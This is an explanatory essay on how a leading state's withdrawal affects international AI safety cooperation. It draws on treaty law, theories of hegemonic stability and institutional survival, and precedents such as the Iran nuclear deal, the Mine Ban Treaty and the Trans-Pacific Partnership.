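# What happens to international AI safety cooperation when a major state leaves

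## What it means for a state to leave AI safety cooperation

International cooperation on AI safety consists of the agreements, institutions and regular meetings through which governments try to limit the dangers of advanced AI. Most of it is recent. The first AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The dangers range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to people losing control of AI systems, and they come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found three common reasons for countries to cooperate: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance takes several governments; the harms cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up.

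A few leading states ("hegemons" in much of the literature on the United States) matter far more to this cooperation than the others because they host the leading developers or bring most of the money and expertise. The United States is the obvious example, and since early 2025 its government has stepped back from parts of the cooperation. The question is how different the future will be if a leading state leaves than if it had stayed. The same question could arise for China, the EU or the United Kingdom. Answering it requires comparing two futures, and we can observe only one of them.

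### What there is to leave

Of the six main things a state could leave, only one is a treaty.

- Summit declarations. Governments have endorsed closing texts at Bletchley and at later summits, including those in South Korea and France. These are political promises and bind nobody.
- The network of national AI institutes. Several governments have set up bodies to test AI models, and those bodies work together in what used to be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* puts the membership at the United States, eight other countries and the EU. Not binding.
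- The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks. Britain's institute published it in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. A government can stop contributing, but the report contains no rules to obey or break.
- The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It will bind the states that ratify it, once it is in force.
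- The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel has 40 members and a three-year remit, and its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies at all. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 UN member states invited to the same table, and its present mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. Neither body can bind a state.
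- The US–China channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 on a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has the two presidents agreeing on those guardrails in Shenzhen on 19 November. These are political understandings between two governments, with no treaty behind them.

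The Council of Europe describes its AI convention as the first legally binding international treaty in the field, but the convention is not yet in force. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The convention requires parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people affected by those systems a way to complain. Under article 30 of *CETS 225* (2024), it enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention therefore needs at least four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

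Even in force, the convention would regulate frontier AI only lightly. It excludes national defence, as well as research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. If a leading state ratified this convention and then left, its departure would reduce safety efforts somewhat, but probably not by much for the most dangerous models.

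### Three ways of stepping back

A *hard exit* is formal withdrawal from a treaty or organisation. No state has yet made a hard exit from a binding AI safety treaty, because the only candidate is not in force. Outside AI, states do make hard exits. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international institutions. Writing for Good Authority, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas count only six of these as formal intergovernmental organisations, meaning bodies with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Six is still a lot, since the United States had previously left 18 such organisations and never more than two in a year.

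A *soft exit* is harder to identify. The state remains a member in name but ends its commitment, for instance by never ratifying what it signed or by cutting all its funds. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened, but had neither ratified nor formally renounced it by late October 2026. This fits the description but is weak evidence of a soft exit, because the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and every other state on the list had not ratified it either.

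The United States remains a member of the network of institutes. But in June 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund, the Commerce Department renamed its own AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and moved its stated mission from advancing the science of AI safety towards evaluating and promoting American innovation. The new name looks like a soft exit, but the centre's work makes that much less clear, since in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The evidence supports calling this a partial soft exit at most, and the example suggests checking what a government's staff do before deciding that it has left.

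*Non-signature* means declining to endorse a new text. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the closing declaration. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A state that never signed has nothing to leave in law, but its refusal can have the practical effect of an exit if the other governments wrote the text expecting it to join. The effect also depends heavily on which state declines. Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru helped draft the Council of Europe convention, and hardly anyone treats their absence from the signatories as a crisis of AI governance.

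### The law of leaving

A government can drop a non-binding commitment whenever it likes, but treaties are subject to the general rules set out in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

Under article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. If either exception applies, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

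States can disagree about what "the nature of the treaty" implies. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), a chapter on these rules, recounts how the jurist Humphrey Waldock tried to settle the question in a 1963 report for the UN's International Law Commission. Waldock put treaties of technical and scientific cooperation among those a state could leave, and disarmament treaties among those it could not. An AI safety treaty that organised joint testing would resemble technical cooperation, while one that capped the training of large models would look much more like disarmament. The drafters of the Vienna Convention found Waldock's lists too divisive and settled on the vaguer wording, so an AI treaty without an exit clause leaves room for a later dispute over whether a state may withdraw.

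Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Rapid AI progress would probably fail the first condition, since everyone who signs an AI treaty now expects it.

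Most treaties avoid these problems by including a withdrawal clause. Helfer found that the usual notice period is six or twelve months, and that the notice is typically a letter of two or three paragraphs giving no reasons. The departing state must still meet its obligations during that period, and it stays answerable for breaches it commits before its withdrawal takes effect. It may also change its mind until then. The Council of Europe convention allows a quicker exit. A party may give notice at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice that arrived on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. Even a short notice period may be long relative to the pace of AI development. The UN scientific panel estimated in 2026 that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which means it would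 double about 1.7 to three times during a standard twelve-month notice period.

Arms control treaties often set a condition on withdrawal. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let the United States or the Soviet Union withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to tell the other side what those events were. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left, has a similar clause. Having to explain itself in public may discourage a government from withdrawing. But the condition can't stop a government that has decided to leave, because the withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events qualify.

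*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) gives the standard account of why states that want a treaty to last still include a way out. It treats an exit clause as insurance, since no negotiator knows how the agreement will turn out. If states can leave a bad deal easily, more of them will ratify, and they may accept deeper commitments than they would if they couldn't leave. But some will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others, knowing this, will invest less in the arrangement. Negotiators therefore have to make exit hard enough that cooperation doesn't break down, but not so hard that governments refuse to sign or sign and cheat.

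Helfer also distinguishes exit from breach. States can often breach a treaty in secret, but they exit openly and lawfully. This gives other states a chance to respond, though they can't use the treaty's sanctions against a state that has followed the treaty's own procedure for leaving. Exit also doesn't always mean that a government is finished with an institution. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, used the loss of its funding to press for change, and later rejoined both.

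States withdraw from treaties more routinely than headlines suggest. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though these were concentrated in only 191 of the 5,416 agreements, about 3.5 per cent. Under article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally remains in force for the remaining parties even if their number falls below what it needed to enter into force. This doesn't guarantee that the treaty remains useful.

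### What changes, and compared with what

The consequences of an exit come in parts that can pull in opposite directions.

The *direct effect* is the change in the departing state's own safety effort and in the share of AI development that the agreement covers. If Britain left the network of institutes and its institute stopped sharing test methods, that would be a direct effect. The *knock-on effect* is the change in what other states do because of the exit. Another government might cut its own institute's budget because Britain left. *Compensation* is extra effort or leadership by other states, or a substitute arrangement, that makes up part of the loss. Canada might take over the projects Britain had been running. Compensation is the part of the knock-on effect that helps, so an estimate that adds the two has to avoid counting it twice.

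Each of these is a difference from the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened had the state stayed. Comparing cooperation before and after the exit gives the wrong answer whenever the cause of the exit was also weakening cooperation on its own.

Comparing cooperation before and after a state leaves can overstate or understate the effect of its exit. Suppose a group of states runs 100 joint safety tests in the year before a leading state leaves and 60 two years later, a drop of 40. If relations among these states were already worsening, and they would have run only 75 tests had the state stayed, then the exit accounts for 15 of the lost tests and the worsening relations for 25. Conversely, if the number of tests rises from 100 to 110 after the exit, the exit may seem to have done no harm, even if the states would have run 130 had the state stayed.

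States do not leave at random, which makes it hard to separate the effects of leaving from the effects of whatever led them to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found, in data on 387 withdrawals from intergovernmental organisations between 1914 and 2022, that governments are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have drifted away from those of the other members, or when their power is declining. A government whose preferences have drifted would probably have done less even if it had stayed. Germany, Italy and Japan all left the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War, and the League then failed, but the ambitions that led those governments to leave were also what the League was failing to contain. With AI, rivalry is the most obvious candidate for such a common cause. A government that thinks it is in a race has a reason to leave a safety agreement, and a reason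 to be lenient with its own developers whether it leaves or not, and so do its rivals.

The date of a state's exit can be unclear. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe exit as a process that can include threats, an announcement, a waiting period, the legal departure and a return. About half of withdrawing states eventually return to the same organisation. Other governments may start adjusting at the first threat, so the period before the legal departure may already include some of the exit's effects.

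The estimated effect of leaving also depends on what staying would have looked like. For the United States since 2025, the comparison could be with an enthusiastic member under a different president, or with the same administration staying in reluctantly. The first comparison makes the exit look far more damaging, but most of that damage comes from the election. The second is the right comparison for measuring the effect of leaving itself.

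### Why leaving can be tempting

Economists call something a *public good* if nobody can easily be kept from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Clean air is the usual example, and a lower risk of an AI catastrophe is also a public good. If testers in Japan find a dangerous flaw in a widely used model and the developer fixes it, people in every country are safer, including those in countries that paid nothing towards the testing.

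A state that leaves can *free-ride*, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. In a trade agreement, the remaining members can take back the tariff cuts they gave the leaver. Helfer notes that whether members can exclude a leaver in this way depends on what the treaty regulates and whether its effects spill over to outsiders. Much of AI safety does spill over, since a published evaluation or scientific report is as useful to a state that has left as to one that has stayed. Members can still withhold some benefits, such as unpublished test results, early warnings of incidents and a say in how the network measures risk. These give states a reason to stay even when they would receive the larger benefit anyway.

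A leading state faces a limit on free-riding that smaller states don't. If a small country stops contributing, others can in principle take over its share of the research, but they can't oversee a leading state's AI developers, which operate on its territory and under its laws. If the leading state stops supervising them, its own population bears the risk along with everyone else.

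## The view that a leading state's exit defeats the effort

The most pessimistic answer is that a leading state's exit ruins the cooperation and that the remaining states can do little about it. They may go on meeting and publishing, but the meetings mattered because the leading state took part. Scholars developed this argument in the 1970s to explain why world trade and finance had been stable in some periods and had broken down in others.

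### One stabiliser

*A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) traces the idea to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who asked in a 1973 book why the Great Depression had been so deep and so long. His answer was that no country was steadying the world economy. Britain had done so before the First World War but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which had the money, was unwilling. Steadying the economy meant keeping a large market open to other countries' exports, lending abroad through bad years and supplying emergency cash in a crisis. All of this is expensive, and other countries can benefit without contributing, but a dominant state may have enough at stake to pay anyway. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The political scientist Robert Keohane, who disagreed, later named the idea *hegemonic stability theory*.

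The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner described a more self-interested leader than Kindleberger's fairly generous one. Gilpin (1987) argued in *The Political Economy of International Relations* that the leader must stop others from free-riding, enforce the rules and get other states to share the costs. It can do this partly by opening its market to friendly states and closing it to unfriendly ones. Krasner (1976) argued in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that other states may also copy a dominant state's policies, even when those policies don't suit them. A leading state that leaves therefore takes away money, enforcement and an example. Gilpin also expected leaders to tire of the role as they watch free-riders gain more from the system than they do.

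Under this theory, losing a leader seems most damaging before an institution's rules exist. Gilpin quotes Kindleberger's later point that states can maintain a set of rules more easily than they can create one. Kindleberger's example was the World Health Organization, which took eighty years to set up even though its benefits were clear. Cooperation on AI safety is still at the stage of creating rules.

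The historical evidence for the theory is thin, however. Gilpin counts only two dominant states that produced an open world economy, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Krasner examined six periods, and only about half fit the prediction well. Cohen adds that American power had not declined nearly as much as the theory's supporters believed. Those supporters were also writing about trade and money, and Gilpin called international security a "more debatable" case.

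Gilpin thought that the leader had to believe in the system as well as be dominant. A reluctant member may provide little money or enforcement and set little example, in which case the effort loses little when that member formally leaves.

### Two losses and a cascade

In *After Exit* (2021), the political scientist Tim Heinkelmann-Wild applied these ideas to what happens after a leading state leaves. The paper describes two kinds of loss through which an exit could do serious damage. It doesn't argue that collapse is inevitable, and most of the institutions in its data survived.

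When a leading state leaves, the institution has less money and expertise, so it does less. It also loses that state's power to reward states that comply and punish those that don't, which gives the remaining members less reason to trust one another. Each of them now has to contribute more to an effort that achieves less, and states that were thinking of joining may stay out.

The institution also loses legitimacy, the belief that its rules deserve to be followed. Governments often look to a leading state to judge what behaviour is acceptable. Once that state has publicly left, a government that never liked the rules can cite the exit to justify breaking them, or promote a rival arrangement.

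The losses of money and respect can make each other worse, because an institution with less money performs badly and loses respect, which makes it harder to raise money. Heinkelmann-Wild warns of a "non-compliance cascade", in which each state that stops following the rules makes it easier for the next to stop.

A leading state's exit could cause a cascade of further exits. Suppose a network runs 100 joint safety tests a year, 40 by the leading state and 15 each by Japan, Canada, France and Kenya. Japan will stay only if the network runs at least 70 tests a year, Canada 50, France 40 and Kenya 20. When the leader leaves, 60 tests remain, so Japan leaves too. The total falls to 45, so Canada leaves, followed by France and Kenya. But if Canada had been willing to settle for 40 tests, the network would have stabilised at 45. A small difference in one member's threshold can therefore decide whether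 the network shrinks by about half or disappears. Nobody has measured these thresholds for AI institutions, so the example shows that a cascade is possible but not that it is likely.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* similarly argues that, in real organisations, one departure need not cause alarm, but several close together can speed an organisation's end. It also allows for a more hopeful case, in which a regional leader leaves to bargain for reform, as the United States did with UNESCO.

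A leading state can also do damage after it leaves. Heinkelmann-Wild notes that it may still control something the cooperation depends on, such as nuclear weapons or a large share of carbon emissions. It may also press weaker states to abandon the institution, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal.

### The Iran nuclear deal after 2018

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from nuclear-related sanctions. Like most AI commitments, the deal was a political agreement rather than a ratified treaty. Its central limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. Iran promised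 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked its compliance.

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November. Many were *secondary sanctions*, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran, for example by cutting them off from American banks. The other five governments wanted to save the deal, but most large companies had far more to lose in the United States than to gain in Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a major gas project, and Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million.

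The Europeans tried to keep trading with Iran. The EU prohibited European companies from obeying the American sanctions, but many left anyway. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European and Iranian traders settle accounts without sending money across the border, and so without American banks. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023.

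Iran kept to the main limits for a year. In May 2019, days after the United States ended its last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, Iran announced that it would cut back its compliance in stages unless the remaining countries delivered the promised economic benefits.

| Date | What Iran did | What it had accepted in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Built up more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | At most 300 kg |
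| July 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5% | At most 3.67% |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Dropped its limit on the number of centrifuges | About 5,060 enriching uranium |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | At most 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections | Wider access for the IAEA |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | At most 3.67% |

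The 2021 steps were much more serious than those of 2019, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent.

The American exit very probably caused the early breaches, since Iran had been complying and linked its first breaches to the trade it had lost. The later breaches are harder to attribute to the exit. Iran's parliament called for 20 per cent enrichment after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and the government announced 60 per cent enrichment two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant. Iran blamed Israel for both. These attacks might have happened even if the United States had stayed, though a working deal would have given Israel less reason to carry them out and Iran more reason to limit its response.

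The exit also proved hard to reverse. The Biden administration negotiated over a return in 2021 and 2022, but the talks failed, partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president wouldn't leave again, which no president could give.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That month Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites during a 12-day war. In August, Britain, France and Germany started the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which returned in late September. Iran declared in October that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

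American and Israeli strikes began a second war in late February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June to end it, but left the nuclear programme to further talks, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). That month, Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit sites under Iran-US deal* that the IAEA's head expected inspectors to get access. But in November they had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By 21 November the talks had stalled over what to do with the enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

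### The same argument about AI

For AI, the pessimistic argument starts from where the developers are based. In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, having backed the first. Osman (2026), a technology writer and former tester of Anthropic's models, responded in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* that the country refusing its support is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Osman saw the refusal as part of a policy of accepting no international, federal or US state constraints on these companies.

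An AI safety agreement without a leading state resembles a climate agreement without the largest emitter. The other governments would be regulating technology they don't build. They can set conditions for models sold in their own markets, but a developer may train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before offering it abroad, and regulators elsewhere might not know it existed.

When a leading state leaves, its rivals may loosen their own limits. Suppose China has restricted some kind of AI agent on the understanding that the United States will do the same. If the United States leaves the agreement, Chinese officials may conclude that the restriction now mainly slows China down. They could drop it even if they still think the agents are dangerous, and American officials could then cite China's decision as a reason not to return. How likely this is depends partly on how close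 the race is.

The episode that Osman describes is weak evidence for a cascade. The report sets no limits that a state could abandon, and the United States had commented on earlier drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the report, called the American decision "largely symbolic". About 30 countries and international organisations still backed the report, including China, the UK and the EU. But a government gives up almost nothing by backing a report, so we can't infer from their support whether they would keep burdensome restrictions without the United States.

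*Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) provides better evidence of the material loss. It concerns help for poorer countries with AI training, computing power and regulation. The United States has closed its international development agency, which ran many digital programmes, and the State Department's Global AI Research Agenda has stopped operating. China, meanwhile, has held AI workshops with participants from more than 40 countries, and Nigeria's government has expressed support for Chinese governance initiatives. Okolo fears that Chinese and Russian influence will shape the rules poorer countries adopt.

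Okolo makes a good case that the United States is losing influence, but a weaker one that cooperation is failing. China and several European governments are paying for similar work, which could make up for the loss, depending on what they teach. However, none of this work involves limits on frontier models.

### Whether Iran was a special case

The obvious objection to using Iran as a precedent is that the deal existed to restrain Iran, so it wasn't an ordinary member. Iran had accepted limits in exchange for trade, and when the trade stopped, it stopped observing the limits. It cited clauses that, on its reading, let it cut back if the other side failed to deliver. This looks more like a response to losing the trade than a case of one state's exit prompting others to leave. None of the five other powers followed the United States out.

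The best reply is that an AI agreement with real limits would have members in Iran's position. A treaty restricting the most dangerous models would mainly restrain the few states that host frontier developers, and each would accept limits in exchange for limits on the others. Limits on the United States would be a large part of what China got in return for accepting its own. If the United States left, China would have much the same reason as Iran to stop complying.

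The five other powers stayed in the deal, but that didn't save it either, because the United States could put pressure on their companies. A leading AI state could apply similar pressure through chips or market access. Okolo reports that Malaysia tightened its controls on chip smuggling to China as countries tried to avoid American economic and immigration restrictions. That case didn't involve leaving a safety agreement, but it suggests that the United States has the means to pressure countries to abandon one.

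This reply is persuasive for a treaty that limits frontier development, but no such treaty exists. Current AI institutions mostly ask their members to test models, share findings and talk. A member can keep doing these things after the United States leaves without putting its own developers at much of a disadvantage, so Iran's response is a poor guide to what that member would do. The outlook would be worse if the United States punished governments for taking part, as it punished companies for trading with Iran.

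## The view that the remaining states can carry on

If members can keep testing models and sharing findings after a leading state leaves, they may not need a leader. People who hold this view usually accept that powerful states founded most of today's institutions, but they think an institution can eventually continue without its founder. They can point to treaties that other governments negotiated or rescued without the United States.

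### Why an institution can outlast its founder

By the early 1980s the United States dominated the world economy less than it had after 1945, yet the trade and monetary institutions it had built were still running. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) argued that even governments acting only out of self-interest keep such institutions going, because they are useful and would be hard to replace.

Keohane starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can sometimes bargain their way out of a conflict without an authority to impose a settlement. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both come out ahead. This result requires clear legal rights, full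 information and bargaining that costs nothing. World politics offers none of these, but international institutions supply a little of each.

International institutions make bargaining easier by providing a regular meeting place, a secretariat and rules that governments don't have to renegotiate for every new problem. For example, Japan and Canada might want to compare how much a new AI model helps people break into computers. If they belong to a network that has already agreed on test formats and confidentiality, their officials can start work almost at once instead of having to settle those terms first.

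Keohane thinks supplying information matters even more, and compares governments to used-car buyers. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer a low price, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Governments likewise pass up agreements that would benefit them when they can't tell whether a partner will keep its word. An institution gives them a standard for judging one another's records and brings their working-level officials into regular contact. A government that breaks the rules on one issue may then struggle to make deals on others.

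Keohane, like Kindleberger, thinks institutions are easier to maintain than to create because the most effort is needed at the start. The economist Oliver Williamson had found something similar in a model of colluding firms, in which conditions have to become much worse to break up a cooperating group than to stop one from forming. An institution can therefore survive in conditions that would have prevented its creation.

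Keohane's argument is encouraging for AI institutions only if they have had time to become useful. He expected the postwar economic institutions to last because they had unusually dense networks of officials behind them, whereas the AI network is a few years old. He was also describing a leader that had weakened but stayed in, and it is harder for institutions to survive when a state leaves while it is still the strongest.

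*After Hegemony* itself contains a warning that applies fairly well to AI testing. When states agree to share research, those with little to contribute have the most reason to join and the least reason to fund their own research. Keohane thought such a scheme would fail without the strong states.

### How many states it takes to replace a leader

In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal made a different argument against the theory of the single stabiliser. The theory assumes that international order is a public good and that smaller states can't join together to provide it. Snidal thought the first assumption held only for some problems and the second was probably wrong even for those.

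By Snidal's reasoning, a group is large enough when its members gain from providing the good even if all non-members free-ride. It also helps if the group is small enough for each member to know that the effort would fail without its contribution.

For example, suppose every $10 million spent on AI testing produces $40 million in benefits worldwide, and several middle-sized states each receive a tenth of those benefits.

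| Number of these states paying $10m each | Benefit to each payer | Net result for each payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4m | $6m loss |
| 2 | $8m | $2m loss |
| 3 | $12m | $2m gain |
| 4 | $16m | $6m gain |

No middle-sized state would pay alone, but three can profit by paying together. If one of the three stopped, the other two would be paying at a loss and would stop too, so the state that stopped first would lose its $2 million gain. If four were paying, any one of them could stop and still collect $12 million, because the other three would carry on. The group therefore tends to settle at three. A leading state that received 30 per cent of the benefits would pay alone, since it would get back $12 million for each $10 million it paid. If it stopped paying, three middle-sized states could take its place.

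Snidal concluded from this kind of model that a leader's decline might leave the world better off, because states that used to free-ride would start contributing and share the burden more fairly.

The arithmetic doesn't show which three states will pay. If six could, each would prefer to be one of the three that don't. Hausken and Plumper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, accept that several states can lead jointly, but find that many different groups could end up leading and that states disagree about which group should. They saw such a struggle between Japan and the European Community. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea could easily have the same argument over AI testing.

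States do have some reasons to volunteer. Heinkelmann-Wild notes that states taking over an abandoned institution can shape its rules, make weaker members more dependent on them, and earn prestige at home and abroad.

### A ban on landmines without the largest military power

In 1997 a group of governments led by Canada, together with a large coalition of campaigners, negotiated a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States took part in the final talks in Oslo but wanted exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The others refused, and the United States didn't sign. The case therefore tests whether states can build an agreement without a leading state, which should be harder than keeping an existing agreement going after one leaves.

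The Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force in March 1999, prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. By late 2025 it had 166 members, though China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States had stayed out. Members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and open trade in the weapon had almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. They have since risen to more than 6,000 a year, largely because of wars in countries such as Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine.

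For many years the United States behaved almost as if it had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. It has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, it stopped producing them in 1997, and it has paid for more mine clearance than any other country. The treaty probably contributed, since most American allies had joined and couldn't lawfully help lay the mines. But the United States had banned exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so it would have shown some restraint anyway. Its policy on use has also changed from one president to the next, and in November 2024 the Biden administration approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

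Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. All six countries border Russia, which has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

The five states had joined without the United States and stayed for years, so America's absence doesn't explain their exits. They left when a state outside the treaty, which they feared, was using mines against a neighbour. The treaty had held most easily among states that didn't expect to need mines. An AI agreement might similarly lose the members that have frontier developers as soon as a rival outside it seems to be gaining an advantage, while keeping the members that have none.

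### A trade agreement that eleven states rescued

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016, and the new Trump administration withdrew the American signature in January 2017. The agreement could not enter into force in its original form without the United States. If some signatories failed to ratify within two years, it required ratification by at least six countries that together produced 85 per cent of the group's output, and the United States alone produced about 60 per cent.

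The other eleven, led largely by Japan, wrote a new treaty that incorporated most of the old one. They suspended 22 provisions instead of deleting them, which left room for the United States to return. The United States had wanted many of these provisions, such as longer copyright terms and long protection for the test data behind certain drugs. The eleven also changed the ratification rule so that no single country could block the treaty. They signed it in March 2018, and it entered into force that December. The United Kingdom joined in December 2024, and China, Taiwan and Costa Rica are among those that have applied.

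This is a clear case of compensation, but the surviving agreement is much smaller. The original twelve members accounted for roughly 40 per cent of world output, and the remaining eleven account for about 13 per cent. The American exit removed about two-thirds of the output the agreement would have covered, even though every other member stayed.

The eleven could also keep the benefits to themselves, which AI testers cannot do. Japan cut its tariffs on Australian and Canadian beef, which put American farmers at a disadvantage and the United States under pressure. Instead of rejoining, the United States made a separate deal with Japan in 2019 that gave its farmers similar access.

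### What middle powers could do about AI

In AI, the states expected to carry on are mostly "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for places that host no frontier developer but have enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies behave. It includes the EU.

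Optimists argue that these places can set standards that companies meet everywhere. A developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules. If those rules require it to change how it trains or tests a model, selling the same safer model worldwide may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over how far this effect extends, since a company can also sell an identical model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to its European customers.

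The remaining states can also cooperate through their national testing institutes. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain's institute had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and found that it could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn from the tests. Britain planned to publish its best testing practices at the institutes' next meeting in July. If a shared method becomes the normal way to check a model, developers have a reason to prepare for it wherever they are based.

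So far, few of the rules on AI safety are legally binding. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions' rules on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the testing bodies lacked the power to act on their findings.

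### Proposals for a coalition

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would turn this scattered activity into an organised group. The most ambitious is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. Members would accept inspections, stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties for a state that pursued forbidden research would rise in agreed steps from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, as if the research were an armed attack.

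The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of world population. Waiting for this threshold protects early signatories from confronting a superpower while they are weak. The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over a fifth of world output but only about 9 per cent of world population, so they would need India or several other populous countries. Each new member is meant to make staying out harder, until one superpower joins and the other can't remain outside alone.

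According to the paper, all of this depends on acting early. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and would bring total victory, even complete isolation may not deter it. A more immediate problem is that members would have to restrict their own use of American and Chinese AI services. The British think tank Chatham House finds that worry about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less willing to support strict rules.

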